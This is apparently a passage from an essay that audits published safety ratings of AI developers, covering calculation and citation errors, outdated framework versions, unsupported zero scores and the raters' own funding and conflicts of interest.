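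All twelve published scores for the group fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. Someone probably used 30% in the calculation where the paper has 40%. The error lowers any company's group score by at most 2.5 points and its total by about 0.1. Rounding turns this into a full point for Anthropic, whose total is just under 34.5% and so rounds down to 34%. With the printed weights, it would round up to 35%.

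This error is minor, and it would be unfair to trust the rating less than one whose makers published no working. A rater who publishes only final grades could have made much worse mistakes that nobody could find. But the error is a good reason to disregard whether Anthropic or OpenAI came first.

### Ways a citation can fail

The simplest failure is a citation that leads nowhere, because the page never existed, has moved or has a mistyped address. Stelling and colleagues' reference list includes a forum post about Anthropic's policy with a faulty web address, in which "https://" is printed twice. Another entry gives the working address but names a different author. A reader can still find the post, but someone who only counted references would think two people had written about the policy.

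A citation can also lead to a real publication that doesn't support the claim. At least three of the paper's 57 references have titles unrelated to the sentences that cite them:

- for the claim that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, a conference paper on robust optimization for planning and control
- for the claim that other industries learned about safety from accidents, a study of how fog affects drivers' speed
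- for the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, a 1997 study of sexual activity and contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria

Three mistaken references out of 57 is about 5%. That is a minimum for this paper, because a reference with a suitable title can still fail to support a claim. The figure can't be applied to other papers. The study of fog is the only support offered for the claim about accidents, so that mistake matters more than the one in the claim about public evaluation, which has other, more relevant references. None of the three mistakes affects a company's score, because the scores are based on quotations from the frameworks.

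A correct quotation can come from the wrong document. SaferAI quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own section on input from outside experts. A citation to "OpenAI's safety framework" could mean either. A reader who opened the wrong one might accuse the raters of inventing a quotation, or might credit OpenAI with a promise that the raters never assessed.

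Stanford CRFM's December 2025 index cites xAI's launch post for Grok 3, although xAI had released Grok 4 in July. The scores may be right for Grok 3, but they don't show what xAI disclosed about Grok 4 or later models.

Even a citation to the right document can go out of date. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and moved away from its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues say that their scores don't cover the new version, but people who repeat "Anthropic, 34%" usually don't mention that the score describes a policy Anthropic has since replaced.

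Raters can also cite a company's announcement as if it confirmed the company's claim. For example, OpenAI's survey answer about outside testing and its article on the subject both come from OpenAI, so they are not independent sources. This may not matter if the indicator only measures what the company has disclosed. xAI's launch post for Grok 3 is a good source for whether xAI disclosed how much computing power it used. xAI claimed in the post to have used ten times the computing power of earlier leading models but gave no amount, so Stanford CRFM scored the indicator at 0. The post would be weak evidence that the tenfold claim was true.

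A score of zero for missing information is the hardest to check. A reader can check a quotation by finding one passage, but has to read the whole framework to check "No relevant quotes found", which appears throughout SaferAI's entries. The rater may also have missed a promise because the company used unfamiliar wording. A company knows its own documents best, so letting it reply before publication would be especially useful for zeros. The raters should publish the reply but decide for themselves whether to change the score, because otherwise the company would gain control over the result.

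### The raters' own interests

Readers can ask raters the same questions about independence and conflicts of interest that raters ask companies. SaferAI has an interest in G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates that it rated, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this interest more than once, including beside the results, but in describing the scoring they do not mention anyone recusing themselves from G42's assessment.

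In one entry, SaferAI gave G42 credit for consulting SaferAI. G42 scored 50% on whether outsiders have validated its models of risk, partly because it named METR and SaferAI as the groups that helped it choose which dangers to monitor. Cutting that score to zero would lower G42's total by one point and leave it in third place. SaferAI's help with the rest of the framework could matter more, since advisers who also write the scoring rules know what earns points. The advice may well have improved G42's framework, but SaferAI isn't the best judge of that.

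SaferAI also has an intellectual stake in the rating. It took its indicators from a risk management framework by its founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues, so companies score well by agreeing with SaferAI about how to manage risk. The framework deserves to be taken seriously because it draws on established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. But a critic who thinks those industries are a poor model for AI would reject many of the scores even if the quotations were accurate.

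SaferAI's funding is harder to assess. According to a grant page on Manifund, a site where grantmakers explain their grants, SaferAI said it can't publicly disclose a detailed list of all its funders. It said it has several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field and may be able to disclose more in private. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, declared no significant relationship with SaferAI's staff beyond occasional conversations.

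According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. If true, these are conflicts of interest that SaferAI should disclose beside a table with Anthropic at the top. But neither SaferAI's paper nor the Manifund page confirms either claim. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants from Tallinn's money, lists no grant to SaferAI in its 2026 round, though that doesn't rule out earlier grants or direct gifts.

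The newsletter also contains errors, which are reasons to check its other claims. It gives $336 million as the amount the funder Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety since 2017, and later gives the same figure for all the funder's causes since 2011. It then describes a $37.8 billion pledge as roughly seven times that amount, but the pledge is more than a hundred times as large.

It also reports that SaferAI downgraded Anthropic three times, but it gives only three scores (2.2, 1.9 and roughly 1.7 out of 5), which can show only two downgrades. The 1.7 appears to be the 34% in SaferAI's paper converted to a five-point scale. SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, while the 34% covers only the company's framework, so some or all of the apparent fall could come from the change of method.

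Tallinn's support for other raters and evaluators is better documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $371,000 grant from him to AI Lab Watch in 2025. Its 2026 list includes at least $775,000 from him to METR, and grants from him and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to EvalEval, the group behind Evaluation Cards. METR's ban on donations from employees of the leading AI companies doesn't cover outside investors. If Tallinn still holds shares in Anthropic, these grants are examples of the donor interests that Bak-Coleman worried about, though they aren't evidence that he influenced any score.

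### A record for rechecking a rating

SaferAI already publishes most of what a reader needs to recheck a score, including its weights, quotations, page numbers and reasons. But its reference for OpenAI's framework leads to the announcement of an update, and for zeros it doesn't record how the researchers searched. A full record for the replication score would contain the following:

| Field | Entry for OpenAI's replication score |
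|---|---|
| Indicator and rule | The question about replication by third parties, with the full rule for scoring it |
| Score and weight | 25%, with a weight of 15% in its group; ten more points would add 0.075 to the total |
| Document and version | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025 |
| Location | Pages 8 and 13, with a link to a saved copy and the date the rater read it |
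| Quotations | Both passages in full, including the conditions on page 13 |
| Kind of evidence | A developer's promise, which doesn't establish that any test took place |
| Reason | Why optional testing earns 25% and not 10% or 50% |
| Search for other evidence | Which documents the rater read, and which words the rater searched for |
| Company's reply | OpenAI's answer and its date, or a note that the rater didn't ask |
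| Raters' interests | Who scored and reviewed the entry, who funds and advises SaferAI, and any work for the rated companies or their rivals |
| Changes | The date, old score, new score and reason for every correction |
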